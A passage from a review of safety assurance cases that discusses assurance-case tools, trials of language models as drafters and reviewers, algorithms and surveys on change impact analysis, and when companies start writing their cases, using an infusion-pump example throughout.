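Three of the nine people Cheng and colleagues interviewed had used tools that their own organisations had developed. One reason may be that some products serve a narrow field. For example, TurboAC's risk tables suit a maker of infusion pumps but would be less useful to a railway signalling company.

Large companies can afford to fill the gap themselves, an option a small manufacturer is unlikely to have. *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production* (Castillo-Effen and Traub, 2026) describes ArcCert, which Lockheed Martin has begun to introduce with backing from DARPA, the US military research agency. It is used from the start of a programme and automates much of the work of gathering material for certification.

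Companies also worry about depending on a tool supplier. Aircraft, trains and power plants stay in service for decades, and their makers need the tools throughout for maintenance and certification. De la Vara and colleagues report that companies in safety-critical industries have had trouble with lock-in, tools that vendors stopped maintaining, and vendors that changed owners. A new owner may raise prices or drop a product, and a company with twenty years of arguments in that product's format has little bargaining power.

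ASCE has changed hands, since its developer, Adelard, is now part of NCC Group. Adelard's *ASCE 5.1 delivers enhanced functionality, support for GSN v3* promises a smooth upgrade, free to customers with a current support contract. This suggests the product is well maintained, but customers still depend on the vendor's decisions, including what a support contract will cost in 2045.

De la Vara and colleagues favour open-source software, which companies can keep running even if the original developers leave. Their European project, AMASS, built an open platform for system models, assurance cases, evidence and compliance with standards. The project tried it in 11 industrial case studies in aerospace, avionics, cars, railways and industrial automation. The platform proved feasible and practitioners liked having the information in one place, but it needed to become easier to use and to work better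 with other tools.

Two of the three authors represent organisations with an interest in this answer: the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts the project, and Tecnalia, a research institute. They acknowledge the drawbacks, however, citing earlier studies that found companies reluctant to use open-source software in critical systems when no outside party was responsible for it. If an open-source tool is abandoned, somebody still has to pay for its upkeep. For a product with a long life, it may matter more that the case can be exported in a standard format or as plain documents. SCSC advises assurance case authors to give particular attention to how long they can support any tool they use.

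Even so, the participants who advised Cheng's team to seek out tools hoped mainly for help with large cases and with change, which the next section covers. Both federal assessors had begun to receive cases manufacturers had built with commercial tools, and said these were usually easier to review. That might be due to the tools, but manufacturers who buy a dedicated tool may also take more care.

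### Language models as drafters and reviewers

Since a case is mostly text, researchers have tried to draft and review cases with large language models. Sivakumar first tested GPT-4 with 19 questions about the rules of GSN, then had it write safety cases for three systems, including one that manages lane-keeping in cars. Sivakumar measured how reasonable GPT-4's cases seemed and how closely their wording and meaning matched the systems' published cases. GPT-4's cases were moderately accurate and close in meaning to the published ones.

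Similarity is a weak measure of safety, though. A generated pump case could match the original almost word for word but omit the branch on wrongly entered doses, which might be the one that matters. The published cases may also have been in GPT-4's training data, in which case the scores would overstate its ability. Sivakumar also warns that the model can invent facts and can answer the same request differently each time.

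*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tests language models as reviewers of assurance cases. The team collected criteria for a good case and wrote them as formal rules, along with the problems a reviewer might find and possible fixes. They put the rules into prompts, asked four models to review GSN cases from healthcare, cars and computing, and scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind. The models found some real problems, but they sometimes made things up, and some of their comments were too general to help an author. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers still need to refine the results.

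A coherent and informative review can still miss the most serious flaw in a case. A more demanding test would plant known flaws, such as a missing hazard or a test report for the wrong sensor, and count how many the model finds and how many false alarms it raises.

All five models in these two studies are now well out of date, so their failings are a poor guide to what current models can do. More importantly, both studies were laboratory exercises. Neither measured whether using a model in a company's project, where the evidence is confidential and spread over hundreds of documents, helped engineers finish sooner or left assessors with fewer faults to find. Faster drafting could also make cases harder to manage by adding to their size, if reviewing doesn't speed up as well.

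### Do practitioners agree that tools are the problem?

Tools were a central complaint in the study by Cheng and colleagues, but only a few of the people Diemert and colleagues interviewed six years later mentioned them. Diemert's team also reports on a 2022 survey by Almendra and colleagues, whose results are closer to Cheng's. The 31 practitioners and researchers surveyed about requirements and assurance cases named challenges that included poor tool support, too little automation and tools that don't connect with the rest of development.

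Diemert's team offers two explanations. The interviews were about assessing confidence, and people may need tools less for assessing confidence than for linking a case to requirements. Or participants may have had more pressing complaints, such as the extra work (mentioned by 13 of the 19) and inadequate guidance (12). The questions were open-ended, so a participant who thought tools were a moderate nuisance might not have brought them up.

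The difference in questions seems to explain most of the disagreement. People who build and update a 500-node case will notice a bad editor every day, while people who judge whether the argument is convincing mostly need time and knowledge. Tools could also have improved between 2018 and 2024, but Almendra's 2022 results make that a less likely explanation.

Some complaints about extra work may be partly about tools. One participant told Diemert and colleagues that asking reviewers to look at every step of a GSN case becomes labour-intensive. One numerical method for assessing confidence requires two numbers for every node, or about 1,000 for a case with 500 nodes. Better software could make those numbers quicker to enter and check, but an expert would still have to choose them.

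## Keeping the case correct when the system changes

An assurance case can become false without being edited, because other people keep changing the system it describes. Managing change ranked second among the challenges in Cheng's study. Even a new case relies partly on estimates of how the system and its operators will behave because, as Kelly and McDermid point out in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, it is usually written before the system has operated.

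### How a case becomes false without an edit

Evidence can become outdated when the product changes, and experience in service can contradict an estimate. If a case relies on a prediction that a part will fail once every ten years, but operators see it fail every two, the prediction no longer supports the claim based on it.

An assumption can stop holding even if the equipment doesn't change. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning alarm, such as the buzzer in some British trains that sounds when a driver passes a signal at danger. The safety case may assume, perhaps without stating it, that drivers will act on the alarm. If the buzzer sounds more often than necessary, drivers may start to cancel it by reflex and drive on.

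A case can also lack a claim that it now needs. After a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air aircraft, regulators introduced a regulation about inadvertent deployment, which an older case might not address. A new component can also leave a claim missing if it introduces a hazard that nobody has analysed.

Regulators expect owners to keep the case up to date as the system changes. Britain's 1994 railway regulations, for instance, required operators to revise a safety case "whenever it is appropriate". But Kelly and McDermid found that standards contained little advice on how to do it. They divide the work into a damage phase, in which engineers identify the parts of the argument that a change undermines, and a recovery phase, in which they repair those parts. A repair can cause new damage elsewhere, so engineers may have to go through both phases several times.

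### Replacing the flow sensor

If the maker of the infusion pump switches to a cheaper flow sensor and leaves the case as it is, parts of the case may no longer be correct. *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) uses three labels for how a change affects a node in the case. "Revise" means the node's content may need rewriting because it refers to something that has changed. "Recheck" means the wording can stand, but somebody has to find out whether the claim is still true or the evidence still valid. "Reuse" means the change does not affect the node.

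A careful engineer might label the twelve nodes like this:

| Node | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sn2, test report on the flow sensor | Revise | It describes a part that is no longer in the pump |
| Sn3, tests of the software that stops the motor | Recheck | The new sensor's readings may arrive later or vary more |
| G3, the pump stops after a calibration fault | Recheck | Both of its items of evidence are in doubt |
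| G1, no dangerous overdose | Recheck | It depends on G3 |
| A1, the hazard analysis is complete | Recheck | The new sensor may bring a new hazard |
| C1, the conditions of use | Reuse | The wards, nurses and drugs are the same |
| St1, the argument over each hazard | Reuse | The approach still makes sense |
| G2 and Sn1, free flow | Reuse | The valve is the same |
| G4, Sn4 and Sn5, wrongly entered doses | Reuse | The dose limits and the screens are the same |

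A1 is the easiest of these to overlook, because it doesn't mention the sensor. But suppose the new sensor's plastic housing can crack when nurses clean it with alcohol, letting fluid leak around the free-flow valve and into the patient. G2 would then be false, even though the valve would still pass every test.

### An algorithm for finding the affected nodes

Kokaly and colleagues set out an algorithm, GSN-IA (for "impact assessment"), that assigns the labels automatically. It needs five inputs:

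- a model of the old system
- a model of the new system
- a list of the elements that engineers added, deleted or modified
- the case, in GSN
- the trace links between system elements and nodes of the case

It also needs a "slicer", a program that works out which other parts of the system a changed part could affect. For the pump, the trace links might connect the old sensor to Sn2, the valve to Sn1 and the motor-stopping software to Sn3. The algorithm then works as follows:

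1. It picks out the trace links that are still valid for the new system.
2. In the old model, it expands the deleted and modified elements to include everything they could affect. The old sensor leads to the motor-stopping software, which uses its readings.
3. In the new model, it does the same for the added and modified elements. The new sensor leads to the same software.
4. It follows the trace links from all these elements to the case and lists the nodes it reaches for rechecking. These are Sn2 and Sn3.
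5. It follows the links from the deleted and modified elements alone and lists those nodes for revision. This is only Sn2.
6. It adds the nodes that depend directly on a revised node to the recheck list. A revised solution affects the goals it supports, so G3 joins the list. A revised context would affect every node that introduces or inherits it.
7. It works upwards from everything on the recheck list, from solutions to goals and from goals to higher goals, until it finds nothing new. This adds G1.
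8. It labels the nodes on the two lists, with "revise" taking priority, and labels all the others "reuse".

The result matches the engineer's table except for A1, which the algorithm labels "reuse" because no link leads there from the sensor.

The original example is a power sliding door on a car, which may move only when the car is travelling at 15 km/h or below. One control unit checks the speed before it powers the door, and a redundant switch cuts the power above 15 km/h. When Kokaly and colleagues remove the switch, the algorithm marks eight nodes for revision and four for rechecking.

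Removing the switch also changes how much evidence is needed. ISO 26262 has four levels of rigour, from A to D, with D the strictest. A requirement at level C can be split between two independent safeguards, one at level B and one at level A. Without the switch, the control unit has to meet level C alone. Its old test results are still accurate, but the engineers may now have to add another kind of test, such as comparing the code with the model.

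The algorithm is conservative, so it can flag nodes that the change doesn't affect. Kokaly and colleagues suggest six refinements. One links system elements to individual terms in a claim instead of to the whole claim. If a revision takes two units of effort and a recheck takes one, this reduces the work on the door from 48 units to 28. Another records which kinds of change each link is sensitive to, but somebody has to judge this correctly in advance. For example, adding "stuck" to the door's possible states doesn't affect a claim about what happens when the door is open, but it would affect a claim about what happens when the door is "not closed".

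These figures come from one small example with made-up costs, so they illustrate how the refinements work but can't be used to estimate what a company would save. The algorithm also can't detect when a new component needs an entirely new claim, a problem Kokaly and colleagues left for future work.

### Why a missing link goes unnoticed

Kokaly and colleagues describe the algorithm as sound, meaning that it misses no affected node. This is true only if the models and trace links are complete. One of their refinements lists complete trace links as a condition.

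Suppose nobody recorded the link from the sensor to Sn2. The algorithm would still reach Sn3 through the software, and then G3 and G1, but it would label the old sensor's test report "reuse". If the system model also failed to show that the software uses the sensor, the algorithm would label all twelve nodes "reuse". It would report no error, because it gives the same label to nodes that the change doesn't affect and nodes that it had no path to.

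A few missing links are enough to cause trouble. If engineers have recorded 95% of the necessary links and a change involves 20 necessary links, the chance that all 20 were recorded is only about 36% (0.95²⁰), assuming the gaps are independent.

Adding more links also creates more work. The pump maker could link every component to A1, since any new component might bring a new hazard. A1 applies to everything below St1, so if the algorithm treats A1 as a context, replacing the sensor would then flag eleven of the twelve nodes, all but C1. On the same scale, the work would rise from 5 units to at least 13. An engineer who regularly gets a list of nearly the whole case may stop reading it carefully.

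A formal proof of the algorithm doesn't remove this weakness. In *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases*, Shahin, Kokaly and Chechik (2021) wrote the algorithm in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also built a version for families of related products and proved that it gives the same answers as running the original on each product separately, but the proof takes the trace links as given.

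In the formal version, only deleted elements lead to "revise", whereas in the 2017 description modified ones do too. If the pump maker recorded the new sensor as a modification, Sn2 would get "recheck" instead of "revise" under the formal version. An engineer would look at the report in both cases, so this difference matters less than a missing link.

### Comparing version numbers instead

Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, start from the evidence. They would give each item an input manifest, which lists everything that went into producing it:

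m = {(a₁, v₁), …, (aₙ, vₙ)}

Each a is an input, such as a design document, and each v is the version of it that the engineers used. If another part of the case refers to a newer version of one of these inputs, software can flag the evidence as out of date. Programming tools such as *make* work on the same principle.

Jaradat and Graydon illustrate this with a system that monitors fuel in heavy vehicles, where running out of fuel can disable the steering and brakes. Engineers had analysed the architecture to show that the software could not get stuck in certain ways. If they moved some tasks from one part of the software to another and called the result version 1.1, the manifest would show that the analysis used an older version.

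For the pump, the manifest of Sn2 might list the flow sensor's specification and the test procedure. But a sensor from another supplier has a different part number, so it doesn't count as a newer version of the old one. If the manifest lists the old part, the software won't flag Sn2 when the sensor is replaced. The maker could list version 7 of the pump's design instead. The software would then flag Sn2 when version 8 appeared, but it would also flag the valve test and every other report based on version 7.

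Manifests are probably easier to keep accurate than trace links, because a test system could record the inputs automatically each time it runs. They could also help with A1. If the maker followed FDA's advice and argued separately that the hazard analysis was complete, the analysis would be an item of evidence with its own manifest, and it would be flagged for each new design version.

The method mainly finds outdated evidence, so engineers still have to work out which claims are in doubt. It also misses indirect effects unless somebody records what each input itself depends on. For example, a fault tree may rely on a failure analysis that relies on a test of how long a part lasts. Jaradat and Graydon had not implemented the method or tried it on a project. It could complement GSN-IA, with the method's manifests identifying outdated evidence and GSN-IA's algorithm tracing the consequences,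 though both depend on what people and tools have recorded.

### What 97 practitioners reported

De la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016), in *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*, asked practitioners how they work out what a change affects. They advertised an online questionnaire in LinkedIn groups and on two mailing lists, and contacted people they knew. They received 129 responses and kept 97, discarding 28 that contained only background information and four that seemed careless. The respondents worked in 16 fields, most often aerospace, and in 28 countries.

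For each of 14 kinds of record, the survey asked how often changes elsewhere had affected the record, and how automated the analysis was when the record itself changed. "Fully manual" analysis meant, for example, reading documents and asking colleagues.

| Record | Analysis fully manual | Affected in most or every project |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions and operating conditions | 68% | 30% |
| Lifecycle plans | 65% | 25% |
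| Staff competence | 64% | 13% |
| Reused components | 59% | 21% |
| Manual checks and reviews | 56% | 51% |
| Safety cases | 56% | 48% |
| Design specifications | 42% | 41% |
| Safety analyses | 41% | 42% |
| Requirements | 40% | 45% |
| Test specifications | 39% | 49% |
| Architecture | 35% | 27% |
| Results from testing tools | 33% | 32% |
| Source code | 32% | 49% |
| Trace links | 25% | 39% |

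Only one of the 73 people who answered about safety cases had fully automatic analysis. The figure for assumptions is more worrying, because assumptions can stop being true without anyone noticing. De la Vara and colleagues link poor handling of changed assumptions to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

They also suspect that many companies neglect their safety cases when other records change. In the survey, 29% of respondents said that changes had affected safety cases in few projects or none, and the researchers found no strong correlation between changes to other records and effects on safety cases. They acknowledge that engineers may instead make most changes before the case refers to the records, or that the changes may not matter to the argument.

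The 29% is not very unusual, however, as the equivalent figures are 27% for safety analyses and 26% for design specifications. Safety cases were also affected in most or all projects about as often as source code. The survey gives good evidence that the work was manual, but much weaker evidence that companies neglected safety cases in particular.

Respondents also rated how often they had met 13 challenges. The most common, by the share of the 90 respondents who met them in most or every project, were:

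- insufficient tool support (50%)
- estimating the effort that a change would take (47%)
- the vast number of records to trace (41%)
- trace links that were too coarse (38%)
- missing trace links (37%)
- determining the effect on safety (33%)
- the time it took to evaluate the consequences (32%)
- the lack of a systematic process (31%)

The next most common problems were unclear trace links and judging the system-wide effect of reusing a component, at 22% each. Assessors' lack of confidence (20%), deciding whether a component was reusable (18%) and overly detailed trace links (16%) followed. More than twice as many people complained that links were too coarse as complained that they were too detailed, which somewhat supports Kokaly's idea of linking to individual terms.

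Tools topped the list of challenges, but of the 76 people who suggested improvements, only 36% wanted better tools, while 67% wanted better information, such as guidance, training or trace links, and 46% wanted a better process. Respondents with more automation complained about tools almost as often as those with less. They may have had higher expectations, or their tools may have listed affected records without helping them decide what to do next.

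The survey closed in January 2014, so its percentages are a poor guide to how much companies automate today. Like Cheng's interviewees, the respondents were volunteers, who may take the subject more seriously than most practitioners do.

### How 14 engineers look for the effects of a change

*Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, 2016) and *Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis* (Borg, Alégroth and Runeson, 2017) describe the work in more detail. Each reports on 14 engineers in Sweden and India at a company that makes industrial control systems. The papers list the same roles and analyse different questions from the same interview guide, so they draw on one set of interviews, and any agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

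The company's software has evolved since the 1980s and has more than a million lines of code. Before developers commit a change, they fill in a form with 12 questions, including which documents need modifying and which tests to run. The completed forms are a crucial part of the safety case the company presents to an outside assessor.

In the 2016 paper, Borg and colleagues estimate that a developer spends roughly 50 to 100 hours a year on this analysis, based on one form a week at one to two hours each. The interviewees' answers varied far more than that. Two put the average form at under an hour, three at one to two hours, four at four to six hours and three at one to two days. At one form a week, the median answer of four to six hours would come to 200 to 300 hours a year. However, a senior engineer in Sweden thought that a typical developer completed only about 20 forms a year for bug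 corrections, which would bring the total back to around 100 hours. The time spent on the analysis is also hard to separate from the time spent understanding the bug. The analysis clearly takes substantial time, but the estimate of 50 to 100 hours is rough.

Of the general challenges, interviewees most often mentioned motivation, meaning understanding why the company needs such thorough analysis. Information overload came next. The engineers found effects on source code easier to identify than effects on requirements, documents and tests. One senior engineer had seen newcomers fill in the form just to move an issue through the process.

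The 2017 paper is about how people find the information. The company had invested heavily in trace links, but only three of the 14 engineers found them very useful for analysing changes. Three said the links did not help, and the rest found them moderately useful or had no strong opinion. One engineer had to look up a document's number in the modelling tool, search for it in a separate document system, and then open two more documents to follow the trail. Another often accepted the links while doubting they were complete. Two said they often knew the connections by heart.

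Nearly everyone read documents and asked colleagues. Most also searched old bug reports, although two complained that the search covered only titles. One engineer kept local copies of documents to consult during the analysis, which is convenient, but the copies may be out of date.

Engineers mostly decided from experience whether they had found everything. One searched the architecture model and related documents, then asked colleagues, before reporting that a change affected no documents or tests. He or she still conceded, "Either there was nothing to find, or I didn't find it". The algorithm's "reuse" label has the same ambiguity. Borg and colleagues consider gut feeling an insufficient basis for safety-critical work, but also found that engineers preferred flexible support to a fixed procedure.

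All this comes from one company that has a strict process and well-kept links for the newer parts of its system. Companies with poorer records probably depend even more on memory.

### Linking the case to development records

Engineers might rely more on traceability links if the links were easier to use. *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2023) proposes a chain of links from the safety case to the code. Evidence in the case links to a fault tree, a diagram of the faults that could combine to cause a dangerous event. The faults link to requirements and tests, and the requirements link to designs and code. A program called SAFA collects records from tools developers already use, such as Jira and GitHub. It compares two versions and highlights additions, deletions and modifications.

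Their example is a system of drones for emergency response, which must stay out of restricted airspace. In the old design, a drone checked continuously for restrictions, but now it checks only when it plans a new flight path. The requirement to fetch airspace data is the same for both designs, so someone comparing only the requirements would see no change. But the requirement links to a fault in which a drone uses stale airspace data. A safety analyst who sees the warning can ask what happens if the authorities close an area while a drone is already in the air.

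The coloured diagram doesn't show why the developers made the change, so Agrawal and Cleland-Huang want developers to record their reasons, the alternatives they considered and the arguments for and against. That would help an analyst who doesn't know the software well, but it adds another form, and the Swedish and Indian interviews suggest that some people would fill it in carelessly. The prototype also shows every change, and separating harmless changes from dangerous ones remains an open problem. The paper illustrates the approach but doesn't test whether analysts miss fewer effects with it.

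Other researchers want to connect the case directly to engineering models. Gallina, Schoenhaar and colleagues describe safety work in the car industry as manual, complex and expensive. They propose safety case models that software can check against models of the system. *Enhancing State-of-the-art Safety Case Patterns to Support Change Impact Analysis* recommends that a safety case refer to every record from the safety lifecycle, so that an automated analysis can find everything a change affects. This would close some of the gaps described above but make large cases even larger.

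Somebody must also keep the links correct. Borg's interviewees in India found a table linking requirements to tests useful but expensive to maintain. A manager said maintenance costs had risen when the company introduced links in both directions, and regarded the increase as necessary to comply with the standard.

A rough calculation shows that finding wrong links can take far longer than repairing them. A case with 256 items of evidence and five links for each has 1,280 links. If 2% of them become wrong each month, engineers have about 26 to repair, which takes a little over four hours at ten minutes each. But if they don't know which 26 are wrong, they have to check all 1,280, which takes about 213 hours at the same rate. Automation is therefore most useful for narrowing the search. Software can easily find links to deleted files or old versions, but it has more trouble detecting missing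 links and links to a current document that is no longer the right one.

Companies could start with the links whose absence would do the most harm, such as those from assumptions and from the evidence for the most serious hazards. The survey and the interviews support considering how easily engineers can follow the links as well as how many there are. Neither study measured whether better links led to fewer unsafe changes.

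### Updating cases for whole families of products

Recent research has extended these methods to products sold in many variants. A pump with ten optional features could have up to 1,024 variants (2¹⁰), far too many to write a separate case for each. In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025) build a single case with labels showing which parts apply to which variants. When the product family changes, their tool identifies which parts of the case need attention, and for which variants.

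The method has to give the same result as analysing each variant separately. If f is an analysis of one product, f↑ is the version for the whole family x, and |c means "select the variant with features c", then for every permitted c:

f↑(x)|c = f(x|c)

For example, if the pump maker changes the software for an optional wireless connection, engineers would need to recheck the affected claims only for pumps that have the connection.

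Murphy and colleagues demonstrate the method on a family of medical devices. Their argument templates are formal enough for a computer to verify, whereas most authors still write claims in ordinary language. Retouniotis, Papadopoulos and Sorokos (2025), in *Andromeda*, also connect safety assurance to system models, with automation and reusable argument patterns.

A single case for the whole family could save much repeated work, but it also spreads mistakes more widely. If someone labels the wireless software as absent from a variant that contains it, the analysis will not flag that variant's affected claims, just as when a trace link is missing.

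## Fitting the case into the development process

The work needed to keep a case correct also depends on when the company began writing it. Some companies wait until the product is finished and assemble the case from whatever documents the project produced. Others begin at the concept stage and revise the case alongside the design. Most practitioners recommend the second approach, but many of their companies don't follow it.

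### A case written last and a case written first

Suppose the maker of the infusion pump builds and tests the pump, and only then asks a safety engineer to write the case. To support G3 (the pump stops before a calibration fault causes a dangerous overdose), the engineer studies the circuit diagram and finds that one processor both drives the motor and decides when to stop it. If that processor freezes with the motor running, nothing stops the pump. No test report can fix this, because the problem is in the design. The company can add a second processor and repeat most of its tests, or it can keep the design and look for an argument that the processor is very unlikely to freeze. With the launch date close, the second option will be tempting even if the argument is weak.

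If someone had written G3 down while the board was still a sketch, the same question would have come up, and answering it would have taken only a few changes to a drawing.

Missing evidence also costs more to collect later. If the usability study (Sn5) left out the screen that warns about a high dose, an author who starts the case late has to ask the company to recruit nurses again, while one who started early could have added the screen to the study's plan.

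An early case contains claims and strategies but hardly any evidence. It has a note in place of Sn2 that somebody must test the flow sensor, with which fluids and by what date. The team replaces these notes with reports as they arrive and rewrites the claims when the design changes. Some of that work is wasted, since designers may drop a valve a month after someone has written three claims about it. *On the Integration of Requirements Engineering and Assurance Case Development* (Almendra, 2023) reviewed methods for building a case in stages and found no empirical research on how much effort a team should put into the preliminary version.

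In a 2016 survey by Doss and Kelly, 29 of 31 respondents agreed that assurance and certification difficulties discovered late had caused significant cost and time overruns. The survey statement included no frequency, so a respondent could have agreed after seeing this happen on only one project.

### Thirteen companies wanted an early start and three kept going

For *The many faces of safety cases*, Stålhane and Myklebust (2023) interviewed 35 risk experts from 17 companies and other organisations, 13 of them Norwegian or Swedish. More than 15 had been assessors, more than 15 had written safety cases, and about half had held more than one role.

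Thirteen of the 17 companies wanted work on the safety case to start as early as possible. Only three developed it continuously, in parallel with the product, and only eight recorded how the product and the case were related. Stålhane and Myklebust conclude that many companies leave the safety case out when they analyse the effects of a change.

So at least ten companies favoured an early start but did not develop the case continuously. A company can, for example, write an outline in the first month and then leave it alone until the assessor asks for it. It then gets only part of the benefit, because the outline may influence the first design decisions but won't influence later ones.

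"Early" is also vague. Stålhane and Myklebust first write that the companies prefer to start on day one if possible, but in their conclusions they write that the companies prefer to start as soon as the safety requirements are ready. On a complicated product, those could be many months apart. There may be no hazard analysis to argue from on day one, and the designers may already have chosen the processor by the time the requirements are ready.

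The counts are a little uncertain, since Stålhane and Myklebust used the interviews both as a survey and as a source of new ideas, and they don't list their questions. Some companies may have followed a practice without mentioning it. The researchers also point out that they interviewed nobody who does practical work on a safety-critical system, such as a software developer. Developers would have to supply the information for a continuous case, and they could have explained what stops them.

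Almendra's survey of 31 practitioners and researchers, conducted online in 2020, gives a rosier picture. Most of the respondents had at least ten years' experience with safety-critical systems, and they worked mainly for consultancies, manufacturers and research institutions. Thirty of them reported how the projects they knew had developed their cases, and they could choose several answers:

- 19 had seen authors construct the case in a parallel process during development
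- 14 had seen authors construct it incrementally, following the project's iterations or milestones
- 7 had seen authors construct it before development
- 6 had seen authors construct it only after development

The difference between 14 out of 30 and three out of 17 probably comes from what each study counted. Almendra's respondents answered for all their projects over the previous five years. Consultants see many projects, and a single incremental case was enough for them to tick the option. Stålhane and Myklebust counted companies. If a fifth of companies worked continuously, half of all consultants could easily have come across such a company.

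### Why companies don't follow their own advice

Ten of the 17 companies wanted a safety case to show that they had followed the relevant standards and regulations. Waiting to write the case can seem sensible for that purpose, because there is little to show until the project has produced its records. The case then works rather like a defence lawyer's file, a comparison Stålhane and Myklebust make. A company that wants the case to improve the design has a stronger reason to start early.

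At many companies, a separate department handles reliability, availability, maintainability and safety, and its staff have to pull information out of the development project. Developers often regard the assurance case as bureaucracy that takes time from "real engineering work". They have deadlines for code and circuit boards, while the case usually has only one deadline, near the end of the project.

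Companies also disagree about whether to write the safety plan or the case first. The plan sets out a project's safety activities, who is responsible for them and when they will happen. Five of the 17 companies told Stålhane and Myklebust that the plan must come first, because it shows how the project will meet the customer's safety requirements, and the case then shows that it has met them. Eleven wanted the case first, so that its claims could determine which evidence the plan has to schedule. One company didn't mention the subject.

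If the pump's manufacturer starts with the plan, it might schedule a standard set of sensor tests and find out later that G3 needs a test with thick drugs. If it starts with the case, it would know about the thick drugs but might write claims it lacks the time or equipment to support. The disagreement over which to write first is mostly about finished documents. A team can sketch the claims, plan the evidence for them, discover that one test is impossible and change the claim, which improves both documents. This only works if someone goes back to the case after writing the plan, and some companies don't update their cases.

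### Requirements work as the place to begin

Requirements engineers find out what a system must do, write it down and manage later changes. They make many of the decisions that an assurance case has to justify, so Almendra asked practitioners about combining requirements engineering with assurance case development.

About 90% of the 31 respondents agreed with developing assurance cases during requirements work, and nobody disagreed. Almendra also asked how often people consulted the case during five requirements activities, and which of the activities could be combined with work on the case:

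| Requirements activity | Case consulted very often or always | Suitable for combining with work on the case |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what people need | 19% | 35% |
| Analysis and negotiation | 26% | 55% |
| Writing the specification | 39% | 81% |
| Validation with customers and other stakeholders | 35% | 52% |
| Analysing change requests | 42% | 61% |

Almendra treats the difference between the columns as a gap between practice and opinion, which is widest for the specification. The gap is probably real, but the table exaggerates it. The left column leaves out everyone who consulted the case "sometimes", and 87% of respondents chose at least "sometimes" for one or more of the activities. The right column includes everyone who thought a combination would be suitable, even if they would not use it often.

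Respondents thought that combining the assurance case with development would help engineers work out, as they write a specification, what evidence would show that the product meets it. For the pump, engineers would soon replace "the pump shall stop quickly after a fault" with a requirement that sets a time limit, because nobody can plan a test for "quickly". One respondent who had investigated fatal accidents thought poorly understood changes were a major factor in about half of them, and wanted engineers to have the case available whenever they assessed a change request.

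Almendra then asked how far the combination could reduce five common problems. The share who answered "to a great extent" was 68% for safety requirements discovered late, 58% for late rework because nobody could build a convincing case, 55% for poor integration between safety and software teams, 45% for poor-quality cases, and 42% for losing the reasons behind requirements and designs. These figures call for some caution because they are predictions by people who chose to answer a survey on the subject, and the respondents with the least experience of assurance cases were the most optimistic about late discovery and late rework.

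Also, 68% of the respondents reviewed cases in most or all of their projects, but only 29% helped to construct them in that many. People who write cases might be less enthusiastic than reviewers about attending every requirements meeting.

Safety engineers and requirements engineers already cooperate, but unevenly. Among respondents, 58% said that safety engineers took part in requirements work in most or all projects, but only 35% said that requirements engineers took part in safety analysis as often. A requirements engineer who never sees the hazard analysis can easily delete a phrase that a safety claim depends on.

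### Short development cycles

Many software teams now use agile methods, building the product in short cycles, often of a few weeks, that each end with a working version. This might suit a case that grows with the product, and most practitioners in Doss and Kelly's survey thought so. Of the 31 respondents, 87% had practical experience with safety-critical systems and 77% with agile methods. Twenty-five agreed that the two could be integrated, and 27 agreed that work on the safety case should continue throughout the product's life.

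Thirteen of them saw a possible conflict in letting requirements change while the deadline stays fixed. Twelve were wary of the 80/20 rule, under which a team concentrates on the small part of the work that brings most of the value. For a pump, the remaining work could include preventing a rare but fatal fault. But 29 thought safety-critical projects would benefit from testing early and often.

The hardest practical problem is that evidence takes longer to produce than code. A team can redesign the pump's dose screen in two weeks, but a usability study with nurses might take two months. The team can note in each cycle which claims the new screen affects and run one study before release. Until then, the team has to mark the evidence for G4 as out of date in the case, or a reader may think the old study tested the new screen.

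Pedersen Notander, Host and Runeson interviewed engineers at four companies in four industries. They found that the cost of certification was tied to how often the product changed, which limited the companies' flexibility, but that iterative processes still helped the companies adapt to customers' changing needs. Both findings make sense if companies change the software often but certify only some versions.

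Researchers have proposed ways to build assurance cases within agile projects, but none of the agile methods in Almendra's review had been evaluated in industry. Doss and Kelly's results therefore show that experienced people consider the combination possible, but give little evidence of how well it works.

### How one fact about a sensor gets lost

Even an early case is limited by the information that reaches it. Suppose the supplier of the pump's flow sensor finds in its own laboratory that the sensor reads too low with thick drugs. If the pump delivers such a drug too fast, the software may receive a normal reading and leave the motor running. The supplier's finding belongs under G3, but it can be lost at several points before it gets there.

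The supplier may never pass it on, perhaps because nobody asked about thick fluids or because the supplier treats its laboratory results as confidential. Mohamad and colleagues heard about this problem in seven two-hour interview sessions on security evidence, at companies ranging from a car maker and a truck maker to medical software developers. Security evidence is often sensitive, and participants at a company that sells engineering tools expected people to become less willing to share it. That reluctance can mean more bureaucracy and longer delays.

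The buyer is still responsible for the product. A participant at the truck maker explained that the company answers to its customers and can never blame the supplier. The car maker's quality expert added that suppliers now have to provide inside knowledge and support for the product's whole life, which can be 15 to 20 years for a vehicle. This had not really been necessary before. A contract that requires only a test report on delivery doesn't oblige the supplier to report a problem it discovers in year six.

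The safety case for a large system such as a train may rest on other companies' safety cases for its brakes and signalling equipment. Stålhane and Myklebust warn that the people writing the main case often have no control over these. Unless the companies have agreed to notify each other, a brake supplier can revise its case without the train maker finding out.

Even if the supplier mentions thick drugs, somebody has to turn that information into a requirement. "The sensor shall measure the flow to within 5%" looks complete, but it gives an engineer no reason to think about thickness. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues complained about missing information, including flawed requirements. Requirements in standards get missed too. Castellanos Ardila and Gallina's *A Personal Opinion Survey on Process Compliance Checking in the Safety Context* asked 15 practitioners, mostly consultants,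 about checking a company's plans against safety standards, and they rated the tendency to miss requirements as a very important challenge.

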